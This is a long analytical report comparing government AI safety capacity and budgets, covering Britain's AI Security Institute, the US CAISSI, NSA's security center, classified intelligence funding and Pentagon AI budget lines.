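# Measuring Government AI Safety Capacity When Defense and Intelligence Budgets Are Classified

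## What safety capacity is and which government budgets are secret

Several governments now run bodies that study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), such as the risk that a model could help someone make a chemical weapon or break into a power company's network. Some are civilian institutes in science or commerce departments, and outsiders can find out what they spend and roughly how many people they employ. Others belong to defense and intelligence agencies, whose spending is largely secret. The main American example is a center at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military and intelligence networks. The NSA has published the center's mission and location, but not its budget or headcount.

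Open and secret bodies are hard to compare, partly because numbers are missing and partly because the bodies do different work under different laws. "AI" in a budget can also cover almost anything from an office chatbot to a drone factory. Any comparison therefore depends on what counts as safety work and on how a government comes to spend money it does not itemize in public.

### The parts of capacity

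AI safety capacity is a government's ability to find, measure and reduce dangers from advanced AI. It consists of skilled people, computing power, money, access to models and authority to act on findings. More of one part does not always make up for a lack of another. A team with too little computing power cannot run long tests on a large model, and even a team with plenty can test only released models unless developers give it earlier access. A worrying result may also lead to no action if the team has neither legal power nor a minister's attention.

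Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), publishes figures for most of these parts in one place. It reports £66 million in funding per financial year, more than 100 technical staff, priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing, and access to leading models before their release. The £66 million leaves out most of the computing power available to the institute. Adding the £1.5 billion would be more misleading, because the institute has priority on national machines that it does not own and that other researchers also use. Companies grant model access by agreement rather than selling it, so a larger budget would not obtain it from a developer that refused.

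Capacity can also fall while funding stays level, so a budget figure can miss the decline. The American civilian body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026). The same report says that officials hired a director in April and fired him within days, that his replacement resigned after a few months, and that the center stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform.

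Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. In October, the news site The Information had reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials there, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The effect on capacity is debatable. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry, while others expect the center to gain prominence and perhaps funding. Either outcome would change the center's authority, but only the second might show up in its budget.

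Shared costs are a further complication in secret agencies. The NSA says its center draws on the agency's existing expertise and knowledge of foreign threats. Other NSA budgets presumably paid for most of that, so even a published budget for the center would understate what its staff can draw on. Money is still worth tracking because governments report it on a fixed schedule and in units that can be added together, but it is a weak proxy for the other parts of safety capacity.

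### Using AI, securing AI and testing AI

Figures for government "AI spending" often combine the money spent on buying and using AI, securing AI systems against theft and tampering, and testing AI models for dangerous abilities. Securing and testing AI contribute to safety capacity, but using it does not on its own. The safety share is the fraction of AI spending that pays for testing, securing or controlling AI, and almost no budget document gives it.

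NIST, CAISI's parent agency, provides an example of AI use. In August 2026 it joined the Genesis Mission, a White House program to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade (NIST, 2026). One of the projects it brought to the program, run with the nonprofit MITRE Corporation, will produce drones for civilian and military customers and aims to use AI to scale up production capabilities tenfold in two years. The people on such a project need to know about robotics and factory lines, but they could meet that goal without learning anything about whether an AI model is dangerous.

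A model-testing team produces measurements. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes one result of such work, a set of 600 chemistry questions called DualChem that the company Scale AI developed in partnership with CAISSI. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, since the same synthesis procedure can be used to make a medicine or a poison. Experts wrote them, and reviewers with doctorates checked them. Scale tested roughly 30 leading models and reported that they were right about half the time, with the best reaching about 67 percent. Its researchers were surprised that models kept answering most questions even after recognizing them as potentially harmful. The developers kept the questions private because a model that has seen a test in training will score well on it whether or not it understands the chemistry.

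A total for "AI at NIST" would include both the drone project and the chemistry benchmark, but the government would know no more about chemical weapons risk if drone funding rose tenfold.

Testers study what a person could do with a model, while security engineers study what an attacker could do to it. The NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page defines AI security as protecting systems "from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing." An attacker might corrupt the training data, trick a working model into a harmful action, or extract secrets from it. Cybersecurity work that uses AI to protect other systems belongs under AI use instead. One example is another NIST project in the Genesis Mission, which will build AI agents that detect and repair attacks on power grids and water plants.

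Some work combines security with use. In 2026 US Cyber Command, the military's cyber operations force, set up a task force to put commercial AI models on top-secret networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which summarizes a Politico story. Most of the technical expertise was to come from the NSA's center. Its engineers would assess how to deploy the models safely, which is security work, but they would do so to support a deployment, which is use. How to divide their salaries between the two is a matter of judgment, even for an accountant with full clearance.

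The effect on an estimate can be large. Suppose, for illustration, that an agency has a $1 billion AI program and spends between 1 and 10 percent of it on safety. Its safety spending is then between $10 million, equal to CAISI's whole allocation, and $100 million, more than UK AISI receives.

### The three bodies and their missions

UK AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its stated purpose is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It tests leading models before and after release, informs policymakers in Britain and allied countries, and funds outside research. Its work is still broad despite the name change, covering cyber misuse, the safeguards that companies build into their products, alignment (whether a system reliably behaves as its makers intend), and control (how to oversee a system that does not).

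CAISSI has changed its name twice. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, a change that FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* interprets as a pivot away from safety. Its present mission, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, is narrower than the British one in some respects and wider in others. The center signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign AI systems and represents American interests against foreign regulation that Washington considers burdensome. That last task would be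 hard to count as safety work under any definition. Because the center's evaluations are unclassified, secret testing is left to other agencies.

General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the agency's AI Security Center in September 2023. Clark (2023) reported in *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* that the center would become a focal point for best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks, and would consolidate the agency's existing AI security activities. At least part of the center therefore regrouped people the NSA already had, so its opening date is poor evidence of new capacity.

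The NSA's security center, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, promotes the secure development and adoption of AI in national security systems and among the companies that supply the military (the defense industrial base). This is mainly security work. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order President Trump signed in June 2026, also gave the NSA a classified testing role. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) collected press reports that the NSA has planned a general reorganization, with a new mission center for AI, to begin in October 2026 and finish in January 2027. If the new mission center deals largely in using AI, a leaked or published figure for "AI at the NSA" would reveal little about the security center.

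### When "artificial intelligence" became "super intelligence"

The American names changed because of an executive order that Trump signed on September 29, 2026. The order makes "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported that evening in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. It applies to correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, according to the full text in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. NIST last modified its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) the next day.

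The exact day each center took its new name is less certain. NIST still used "CAISI" in the title of its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16, and the press was using "CAISSI" by October 12. Politico's account of the Cyber Command task force, which dates from after April, uses the NSA center's old name. Both centers were very probably renamed within days or weeks after the order.

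The change of term affects any count of government AI activity. The order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, but it exempts statutes and does not require agencies to alter old contracts, grants or regulations. American records therefore use both terms, and a search for "artificial intelligence" alone would show a sudden, false drop in activity in the autumn of 2026. The definition may also change, because Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to propose a new legal definition of "super intelligence". A broader or narrower definition would move programs into or out of the category even if the programs themselves stayed the same.

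### How American secret budgets work

The U.S. budget process begins with the President's request. Congress then grants an appropriation, which may be larger or smaller than the request, and the amount agencies finally spend is called the outturn. The public can follow much of this by program for civilian agencies such as NIST. Intelligence budgets go through the same steps, but most of the documents are secret.

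Intelligence funding is divided between two programs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), the National Intelligence Program (NIP) serves policymakers' strategic needs, while the Military Intelligence Program (MIP) supports tactical military requirements and operations. The Pentagon builds the MIP through its ordinary planning process. The Director of National Intelligence oversees the NIP, and the director's chief financial officer prepares the justification books that go to Congress with the budget request. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Evaluation (IPPBE) Process* notes that those books are classified.

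Congress reviews classified budgets in closed sessions. Its intelligence committees authorize the programs, and its appropriations committees provide the money. The program amounts go into a classified annex, a secret part of the law that the public text refers to but does not print. Members of Congress can read the annex under security rules.

According to the Congressional Research Service, NIP funds sit in the budgets of separate departments and are "fenced", meaning a department cannot cut them or spend them on something else without permission. The CIA's money is hidden inside the Defense Department's budget, though the CIA is not part of that department. The Federation of American Scientists, a group that campaigned for disclosure, called this practice deliberately misleading, and it does make the published defense total larger than what the military itself receives.

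The public sees only a top line, a single total with no breakdown. Even that was secret until 2007, apart from releases in 1997 and 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service. When the Federation of American Scientists sued for the budget request in 1999, Director of Central Intelligence George Tenet swore that the figure would give foreign services "a valuable benchmark" for frustrating American programs, and the judge sided with him. A law carrying out the 9/11 Commission's recommendations then forced the first regular disclosure of the total, as the federation's *9/11 Bill Requires Intelligence Budget Disclosure* reported. A later act also required disclosure of the request. The government first published one in February 2011, $55 billion for the NIP in fiscal year 2012, according to the federation's *A New Milestone in Intelligence Budget Disclosure*. Tenet's successors published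 the request despite the harm he had predicted, and the federation took the reversal as evidence of how subjective such classification decisions are.

The U.S. Code now requires the President to disclose the total National Intelligence Program (NIP) request when he sends his budget to Congress, and the Director of National Intelligence to disclose the total appropriation within 30 days after the end of the fiscal year. The President can waive these requirements on national security grounds. The law does not require a breakdown or disclosure of actual spending. Military Intelligence Program (MIP) totals are also published, but a note in the U.S. Code describes this as recent practice.

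A top line sets a bound, the highest or lowest value a hidden quantity can have. No program inside the NIP can cost more than the whole NIP. This bound is nearly useless for estimating AI safety spending, because the two intelligence programs together total around $100 billion a year, about ten thousand times CAISSI's allocation. The NSA center may not be funded through them. It is part of the agency's cybersecurity mission, which could draw on ordinary defense money, and the defense budget also has classified lines.

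### Britain's single account

Britain funds its three main intelligence agencies through one budget, the Single Intelligence Account. The agencies are MI5, which handles security at home, the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), which works abroad, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency that is the NSA's closest counterpart. The Treasury settles the total with the agencies, and Parliament then votes on it as one sum in the annual spending estimates, alongside the budgets of ordinary departments. The division among the three agencies is secret.

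The agencies do publish a joint financial statement, which gives both the sum Parliament voted and the amount actually spent. In that respect Britain discloses more than American law requires. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, audits the accounts. The Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members come from both Houses and have access to secret material, examines the detailed spending in private and publishes reports with the sensitive figures blanked out.

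UK AISI is outside this arrangement because its money comes through DSIT, though its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously GCHQ's chief AI officer. GCHQ also contains the National Cyber Security Centre, whose work includes advising British organizations on protecting AI systems. That is safety work by the definition above, but no published figure separates it from the rest of the Single Intelligence Account. The £66 million for UK AISI is therefore a lower bound on what Britain spends on AI safety, and the account doesn't show how much higher the true figure is.

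## Published budgets and staff of the civilian institutes

UK AISI gives its yearly funding as £66 million, but that was its opening allocation for 2025–26, a financial year that ended in March 2026. The British government raised the sum during that year and has since cut it to £60 million. The American center's funding is harder to establish because figures of $10, $11, $15, $27 and $28 million are all in circulation. Most of them are accurate but refer to different years and different pots of money, and the two largest are sums the administration has requested from Congress.

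### What UK AISI receives

DSIT set the £66 million when it allocated its research budget for 2025–26. In a later memorandum to Parliament on changes to that year's budget, it put the figure at £69 million. The plan for 2026–27 is £60 million, a 13 percent fall that DSIT (2026) attributes to the Spending Review, the Treasury's multi-year settlement of departmental budgets. DSIT plans to keep the institute's budget at £60 million a year through 2029–30, and its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) gives the four-year total as £240 million. At 2 percent inflation, £60 million in 2029–30 would be worth about £56.5 million in 2026–27 prices.

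None of these sums binds the department. DSIT publishes the institute's figure in a table that a committee of MPs requested, and describes the table as context rather than a firm spending commitment. Parliament votes on much larger blocks of money. AI shares a block with broadband, broadcasting and telecoms research, and the block's capital budget for 2026–27 is £451 million. Ministers can move money during the year as underspends appear. The £69 million final budget is therefore the nearest British equivalent to an appropriation for the institute.

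The figures also cover only research and development under the international Frascati definition, which includes researchers' pay. DSIT may pay some of the institute's policy advisers and administrators from other budgets, in which case £60 million understates the full cost.

UK AISI's actual spending in 2025–26 is less clear. DSIT's accounts for the year list spending by main area, including bodies such as the Met Office and the UK Space Agency, but have no row for the institute. The department as a whole spent 99 percent of its capital budget, which covers research under government accounting rules. If UK AISI did the same, it spent a little over £68 million. This inference is weak because DSIT's AI group underspent by £21.3 million on a supercomputer project, so at least one AI budget did not follow the department's average.

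The record before 2025 is worse, because DSIT recorded no research spending for the institute in 2024–25 and explained that the institute was "established at the start of 2025-26." The institute dates from 2023 and was testing models well before it had a budget line, so its earlier costs were presumably recorded under another heading. Anyone who took the memorandum literally would conclude that British spending on AI testing rose from nothing to £69 million in a single year.

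The series will break again because the new prime minister moved the institute out of DSIT after the change of government in July 2026. Responsibility for it moves to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* places it in a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which also houses a taskforce on AI strategy. Future accounts should therefore report the institute's money under a different department. Figures for past years may also change, because departments often restate them after such transfers, as DSIT did when it took over cybersecurity teams from the Cabinet Office in 2025.

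DSIT's accounts repeat the institute's own figure for technical staff but give no figure for staff who work on operations, policy advice or grants.

### What CAISSI receives

The American budget documents all predate the center's latest name and use the name CAISI. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants Congress to increase the center's funding, explains two of the figures. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), which left NIST free to spend less.

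The center also has a $10 million loan for fiscal 2025 and 2026 from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to federal agencies' technology. Adding half of it to the appropriation gives $15 million for 2026. The government made the loan before the center took on its present mission, for the narrower purpose of evaluating AI models so that federal agencies could adopt them safely. IFP counts it anyway because the work overlaps.

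The loan may also appear in NIST's accounts. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows a $4.3 million transfer in fiscal 2025 for "IT modernization" from the General Services Administration, the agency that manages the fund. NIST does not name the fund, but the transfer is close to half the loan and is probably its first installment. If so, about $5.7 million was left for 2026. Once the loan runs out, the center will rely on its appropriation.

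NIST's budget submission for fiscal 2027 requests an increase of $16 million for the center on top of a base of $11 million, for a total of $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides that two NIST officials presented in June, shows the same request taking the center from $11.0 million to $28.0 million.

NIST does not reconcile these numbers, but the slides may count an inflation adjustment twice. CAISSI is one part of NIST's AI program, which received $56.0 million for 2026. NIST requested $73.0 million for the program for 2027, adding $0.947 million for inflation and $16.053 million of new money, or exactly $17 million in total. If NIST credited both additions to the center, CAISSI's $10 million would become $10.947 million after inflation, which rounds to $11 million, and the new money would bring it to exactly $27 million. The slides would then have added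 the full $17 million to a base that already included the inflation adjustment. It is also possible that the base really is $11.0 million and that the slides credit the center with inflation money meant for the whole program. In either case, $27 million is the better figure for the request.

The submission describes this increase in more detail than any public document describes the center's existing work. NIST would spend $11 million of it on rapid testing of American and foreign models, and $5 million on research and published evaluations. It would create 34 positions, including AI research scientists, evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in cyber offense. Most of the technical posts would pay $143,913 or $169,279 a year. NIST counts the 34 positions as 25 full-time equivalents in the first year because it assumes the equivalent of a quarter of them will be vacant. Pay and benefits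 account for $5.1 million, less than a third of the increase. Research contracts, outside services and grants account for another $5.9 million.

NIST expects the center to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 with the increase and four without it. The center has stopped publishing such reports, so even four would be an improvement.

NIST does not publish a headcount for CAISI in this submission, but its AI program as a whole has 93 positions for 2026, equivalent to 82 full-time staff. That is a loose upper bound on the number of people CAISI can employ from this budget line, which also pays for NIST's other work on AI measurement and standards.

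The program's accounts also show that spending can differ substantially from an appropriation. Congress gave the program $51.0 million in fiscal 2025, and NIST obligated, or legally committed, $38.2 million, leaving about a quarter unobligated. NIST then planned to obligate $70.0 million in 2026, when new funding was $56.0 million. Carried-over funds explain most of the difference. The accounts do not show whether CAISI underspent. If it underspent at the program's rate, it would have obligated about $7.5 million of a $10 million appropriation in the first year.

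### The 2027 bills in Congress

Congress has yet to enact CAISSI's budget request. The draft the House was considering in June gave NIST's laboratory programs $725.4 million, $3.8 million less than the administration requested, according to Gates and Szakal. It gave NIST as a whole $1.3 billion, compared with a request of $854 million. All of the extra money is for local projects chosen by members of Congress and a manufacturing program that the administration wanted to close.

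The administration's budget pays for AI work by cutting other research, including $29.5 million from quantum science and $20.4 million from biotechnology. The House total for laboratories is about the same, so each cut the House reverses leaves less for CAISSI. NIST's slides do not include a House figure for CAISSI.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the fields that NIST's funding should support. Its summary gives no dollar amount for AI or for the center.

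NIST's June briefing listed both chambers' bills, and the work of reconciling them, as still in progress. Fiscal 2027 began on October 1. When a year opens without new appropriations, Congress usually extends the old ones temporarily, which would hold CAISSI at about its 2026 level. In November, the Associated Press still put the center's funding at $10 million, so there is no sign yet that the increase has become law.

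The table below shows both bodies' figures. A dash means that none of these documents gives a separate sum for that body.

| Body and year | Request or plan | Appropriation or final budget | Outturn |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, 2023–24 | – | – | – |
| UK AISI, 2024–25 | – | – | No research spending recorded under its name |
| UK AISI, 2025–26 | £66M | £69M | – |
| UK AISI, 2026–27 | £60M | – | Year under way |
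| CAISSI, fiscal 2024 | – | – | – |
| CAISSI, fiscal 2025 | – | Part of a $10M loan, probably $4.3M | – |
| CAISSI, fiscal 2026 | – | Up to $10M, plus the rest of the loan | – |
| CAISSI, fiscal 2027 | $27M ($28M in NIST's slides) | No sign of enactment by November 2026 | Year under way |

The outturn column is nearly empty, a poor result for two bodies that count as transparent. Both governments publish planned spending on their institutes but report actual spending only as part of a larger total.

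### Six times or eight times

Published comparisons put UK AISI's funding at either almost six or about eight times CAISI's. Both ratios are defensible, and they differ mostly because the higher one excludes the loan. At $1.33 to the pound, £66 million is about $88 million, or 5.9 times the $15 million that includes the loan. Without the loan, the ratio is about eight, whether £60 million ($80 million) is compared with a $10 million appropriation or £66 million with an $11 million base.

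The two countries' financial years also differ. America's fiscal 2026 overlaps with the second half of Britain's 2025–26 and the first half of its 2026–27. The British funding for the same period is half of £69 million plus half of £60 million, which is £64.5 million, or about $86 million. That is 8.6 times CAISI's appropriation, or 5.7 times its funding including the loan.

The exchange rate matters less than either choice. Raising it from $1.25 to $1.40 per pound increases the ratio of £60 million to $10 million from 7.5 to 8.4. If the 2027 request of $27 million were enacted, the British lead would shrink to about three to one.

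The figure that includes the loan is better for judging how much work CAISI could do in 2026, but the appropriation alone, which gives a ratio of eight or more, is better for judging the American government's longer-term commitment to the center.

### Estimating capacity from tasks

IFP estimated what CAISI's work would cost, starting from the jobs that the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan and the Commerce Secretary's announcement about the center had assigned to it. IFP sorted these jobs into four groups and estimated how many people each would need, after speaking to members of leading AI evaluation organizations and looking at staffing in peer institutions such as UK AISI.

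IFP then converts the staff numbers into a budget. It multiplies a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, by 1.8 to cover benefits and internal costs, which makes about $350,000 per post. The multiplier comes from NIST's own ratio of operating costs to salaries. IFP adds 10 percent for overhead, and to that subtotal it adds another 10 percent for contracts and grants and 8 percent for computing.

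The estimate comes in two versions. A "limited" center at $26 million a year could run basic evaluations and write baseline standards. It could also follow the main risks, but it would have little time for industry or foreign partners. An "equipped" center that carried out every task would need $84 million:

| Part of the $84 million case | Cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5M |
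| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6M |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7M |
| Sharing findings and working on international standards | $10.2M |
| Leadership, support staff, overhead, contracts and computing | About $32M |

The first four amounts are IFP's and the last is the remainder.

The model's unit cost is fairly close to the one in NIST's own plans. It comes to about $454,000 per post, including overhead, contracts and computing, while NIST's requested increase works out at $472,000 for each of its 34 new positions. NIST pays its people less than IFP assumes but sets aside more for contracts and equipment.

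The number of posts is a less certain part of the model. IFP used UK AISI as one of its guides to staffing, so the similar cost of the equipped center and the British institute is not independent evidence that $84 million is right. IFP also acknowledges that the flat salary overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers. Computing is perhaps the weakest assumption. At 8 percent, it comes to less than $6 million a year in the equipped case, and tests of models that act on their own for many hours could plausibly cost more.

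The answer also depends on CAISSI's list of tasks, which includes work outside safety, such as running hackathons and tracking how other countries adopt AI. Building and running evaluations, the work closest to AI safety capacity, accounts for $38.3 million of the $52 million that IFP assigns to the four groups. The AI Action Plan only recommends these tasks, so CAISSI could legally drop some of them.

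IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on its center if it gave it the same share of the government budget that Britain gives UK AISI. That number is sensitive to which national total is used. It is also a poor guide to need, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one. The task-based figure is more useful, and it can be calculated without budget figures, from a list of duties and the cost of each post.

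### Staff, computers and grants

IFP allowed one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, a ratio it describes as in line with UK AISI's. On that basis, UK AISI would have at least 110 to 117 people. The same model gives a rough ceiling for CAISSI. At $350,000 a post, $10 million pays for at most 28 people and $15 million for at most 42, assuming the center spends nothing on computing or contracts. UK AISI would then have at least 2.4 times as many technical staff as CAISSI has total staff, and probably more. The upper limit of that ratio is unclear without a CAISSI headcount.

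Divided among 100 technical staff, the British institute's £60 million comes to £600,000 each (about $800,000), far above IFP's full cost per post. The true figure is lower because the institute has more than 100 technical staff, but much of its money evidently goes to things other than technical salaries, most likely grants and computing.

Borrowed staff can make a published budget understate or overstate an institute's capacity. An agency can lend an employee to CAISSI without repayment and go on paying the salary from its own budget. IFP lists such loans among the stopgaps open to the center. Five borrowed engineers at $350,000 each would cost their home agencies $1.75 million, which equals 17 percent of CAISSI's appropriation but only about 2 percent of UK AISI's budget. CAISSI's budget overstates its capacity if its employees work for the White House while NIST keeps paying them.

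The British institute has an advantage in computing because DSIT pays for the shared national machines from a separate budget line. DSIT is spending £1 billion to expand them twentyfold. Spending on the expansion rises in 2026–27, when the institute's own budget falls, so UK AISI may be able to run more experiments on less money. There is no published figure for how much of the machines the institute uses. If it used 5 percent of £1.5 billion worth of computing, and the machines lasted five years, the benefit would be worth £15 million a year, a quarter of its budget.

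Grants, by contrast, pay people outside government. AISI reports more than £15 million in grant funding. Its Alignment Project has £27 million for researchers, including money from partners. The partners' share never passes through the institute's budget, so adding the £27 million to the £60 million would overstate British government spending. Subtracting it would also be wrong, both because it includes the partners' money and because research grants often run for more than one year. Whether to count the government's own share depends on the purpose of the comparison, because the research may well make AI safer but does not give ministers a team that can test new models at short notice.

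These choices can change the ratio considerably. Comparing £60 million for UK AISI with $10 million for CAISI gives eight to one. Adding £15 million for free computing raises the ratio to ten. Leaving computing out, deducting £15 million as though UK AISI paid every grant in one year, and counting $15 million for CAISI lowers it to four. Both extremes are unlikely, and UK AISI is well ahead in either case. Six to eight is a reasonable estimate for 2026, but the data probably don't support a more precise figure.

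### Other countries

Fewer figures are available for other civilian bodies, and many date from when a government announced the body. Canada launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, roughly US$7 million a year. In May 2024 the European Commission said its AI Office would employ more than 140 people. Japan's institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body with many other duties. The table lists these launch figures, with a dash where a figure is missing.

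| Body | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50M over five years | – |
| EU AI Office | – | More than 140 planned |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | – | – |

The European AI Office's planned staff of 140 is not directly comparable with UK AISI's 100 technical staff. The office enforces the European Union's AI law, and its planned staff included lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists. It may have far fewer people than UK AISI who can test a model.

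## Unclassified defense budget requests

Each year the US Defense Department sends Congress a public budget request with thousands of program lines. For fiscal 2027 it requested $58.5 billion for AI and for the networks that link commanders across the armed services, almost 6,000 times CAISI's appropriation. Most of that money would buy data centers and computer chips. Congress has not funded the largest part, and outsiders can identify almost none of the total as safety work.

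The department has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025, and its recent budget documents carry that name.

### From headline to budget line

Journalists usually start from the department's headline categories, which officials present at a press briefing and in a summary such as the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book*. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that the $58.5 billion is one of these categories. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* gives two of its parts, $46 billion for a "sovereign AI arsenal" and $6.8 billion for building AI into existing military platforms and office systems. The remaining $5.7 billion presumably covers command systems such as Maven, a program that uses AI to help analysts find targets.

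The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists research lines and its *Procurement Programs (P-1)* (2026) lists purchases. The department lists operating costs separately. Each line has a code, a name, an organization and an amount. An annex to the department's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) puts all three kinds of spending in one table for the part of the 2027 request that includes the AI arsenal. The headline $46 billion is on three lines of that table, and only one has "artificial intelligence" in its name.

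That line is worth $4.2 billion. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* found it in the procurement list and described it as the program's entire documented budget history. The amount is correct, but it is only 9 percent of the arsenal's total. Another $12.3 billion is not in the procurement list because it is in the operating budget of the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the military's networks. The largest sum, $29.5 billion, is in the procurement list as "Major Equipment, OSD", a general line for the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

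The justification book for that office, part of the Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget* (2026), shows how much one program can distort a general budget line, in this case one whose name might suggest office equipment. It lists $213 million in ordinary procurement money for the office and another $30.5 billion that depends on a special bill. Of the $30.5 billion, $29.5 billion is for the AI arsenal and $1 billion is for a new investment fund.

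Most lines also have a justification sheet, which sets out the purpose, planned work and amounts for each project. The published description of the AI arsenal is a single paragraph. The department wants to replace clusters of chips that different offices bought separately with shared computing centers in the United States and abroad, and to have portable computing units for the field. Despite the word "sovereign", some of the money would go to facilities that contractors own and operate.

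The last step is to judge whether a line pays for AI use, security or testing. The arsenal counts as AI use because its description covers computing for military operations and includes nothing for testing models or protecting them from attack. Computing power is part of safety capacity, and testers could use the same machines, so the classification might change if the department reserved some of them for testing. The table applies the method to every line in the "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy" section of the special request, which totals $102.5 billion.

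| Program | Name of the budget line | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI infrastructure | Defense Information Systems Agency (operating costs) | $12.3B | AI use |
| Sovereign AI infrastructure | Sovereign Artificial Intelligence (AI) Infrastructure | $4.2B | AI use |
| Sovereign AI infrastructure | Major Equipment, OSD | $29.5B | AI use |
| Drone Dominance | Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $53.6B | AI use, with some testing |
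| AI-Enabled Deterrence | Multi-Domain Joint Operations | $2.4B | Details classified |
| AI Pace Setting Projects | Alpha-1 Development Activities | $0.5B | AI use |

Searching the line names for "artificial intelligence" would find 4 percent of the money. Searching program names would find more but would miss the drones, which may contain more AI than some programs with AI in their titles.

Professional analysts also have trouble tracing budget totals to specific lines. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) tracks the request for selected weapon systems. The department's own summary reported $13.5 billion for defenses against hypersonic missiles, but the service's analysts could not identify all the lines that made up the sum and left the program out of their table.

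### What counts as AI

Estimates of defense AI spending have differed for years, largely because people count different things. For fiscal 2020, the Department of Defense put its AI spending at $927 million. Bloomberg Government, a research service for companies that deal with the government, counted about $4 billion in the same year's defense research budget by looking for programs that involve AI or machine learning. If a $100 million aircraft program includes $5 million of work on image recognition, one analyst can reasonably count $5 million and another $100 million.

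The department later tried to list its AI projects. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2022 that the list had reached 685 projects by April 2021. The list left out classified projects, and the GAO found that the department had no overall plan for completing it. Even a complete list would be a poor guide to spending, because it would count a small study and a major weapons program as one project each.

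The fiscal 2026 request shows more clearly how a definition can inflate a total. The department asked for $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, and about 88 percent of that was for aerial vehicles ($9.4 billion), maritime vehicles ($1.7 billion) and underwater vehicles ($734 million). The other $1.6 billion was for everything else, including ground vehicles and the software that lets different machines work together. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) more accurately describes the same $13.4 billion as a request for "autonomous systems".

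The amount that went to AI in any ordinary sense was probably more than $1.6 billion and far less than $13.4 billion. The $13.4 billion category does not separate the cost of the software that guides an autonomous drone from the cost of its engine and airframe, and it can also include aircraft that a person flies by remote control.

The department used different categories in fiscal 2027, so the increase from $13.4 billion to $58.5 billion does not mean that AI spending more than quadrupled. The new category consists mostly of computing and leaves out most of the drones. The closer equivalent to the 2026 figure is the $54 billion that MeriTalk reports for autonomous and remotely operated systems.

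Most of that $54 billion belongs to Drone Dominance, the program to be run by the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon team set up in 2025 to find and test drones for the armed services. DefenseScoop noted that the group's budget would grow from $225.9 million to as much as $54.6 billion, an increase of more than 24,000 percent. The Department of War overview divides $53.6 billion of the new money into five parts:

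| Part of Drone Dominance | Amount |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned vehicles | $16.9B |
| Defense against enemy drones | $14.4B |
| Logistics, including leased sites and containers | $13.5B |
| Software and controls that let machines act together | $4.5B |
| Personnel, exercises and training | $4.3B |

Only the $4.5 billion for software and controls, 8 percent of the program, is clearly spending on autonomy. Some of the vehicles and anti-drone weapons will also contain AI, but the breakdown does not show how much. A careful analyst could therefore count anywhere from $4.5 billion to about $36 billion of the program as AI, where the higher figure includes all the vehicles and anti-drone weapons.

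Several of the commonly cited 2027 figures also include others. The next table shows these overlaps and how much of each figure depends on the special reconciliation bill mentioned above.

| Figure | What it covers | Overlap | Depends on reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $58.5B | AI and joint command systems | Contains the $46B | At least $46B |
| $46B | Sovereign AI arsenal | Inside the $58.5B | All |
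| $4.2B | The line named for AI infrastructure | Inside the $46B | All |
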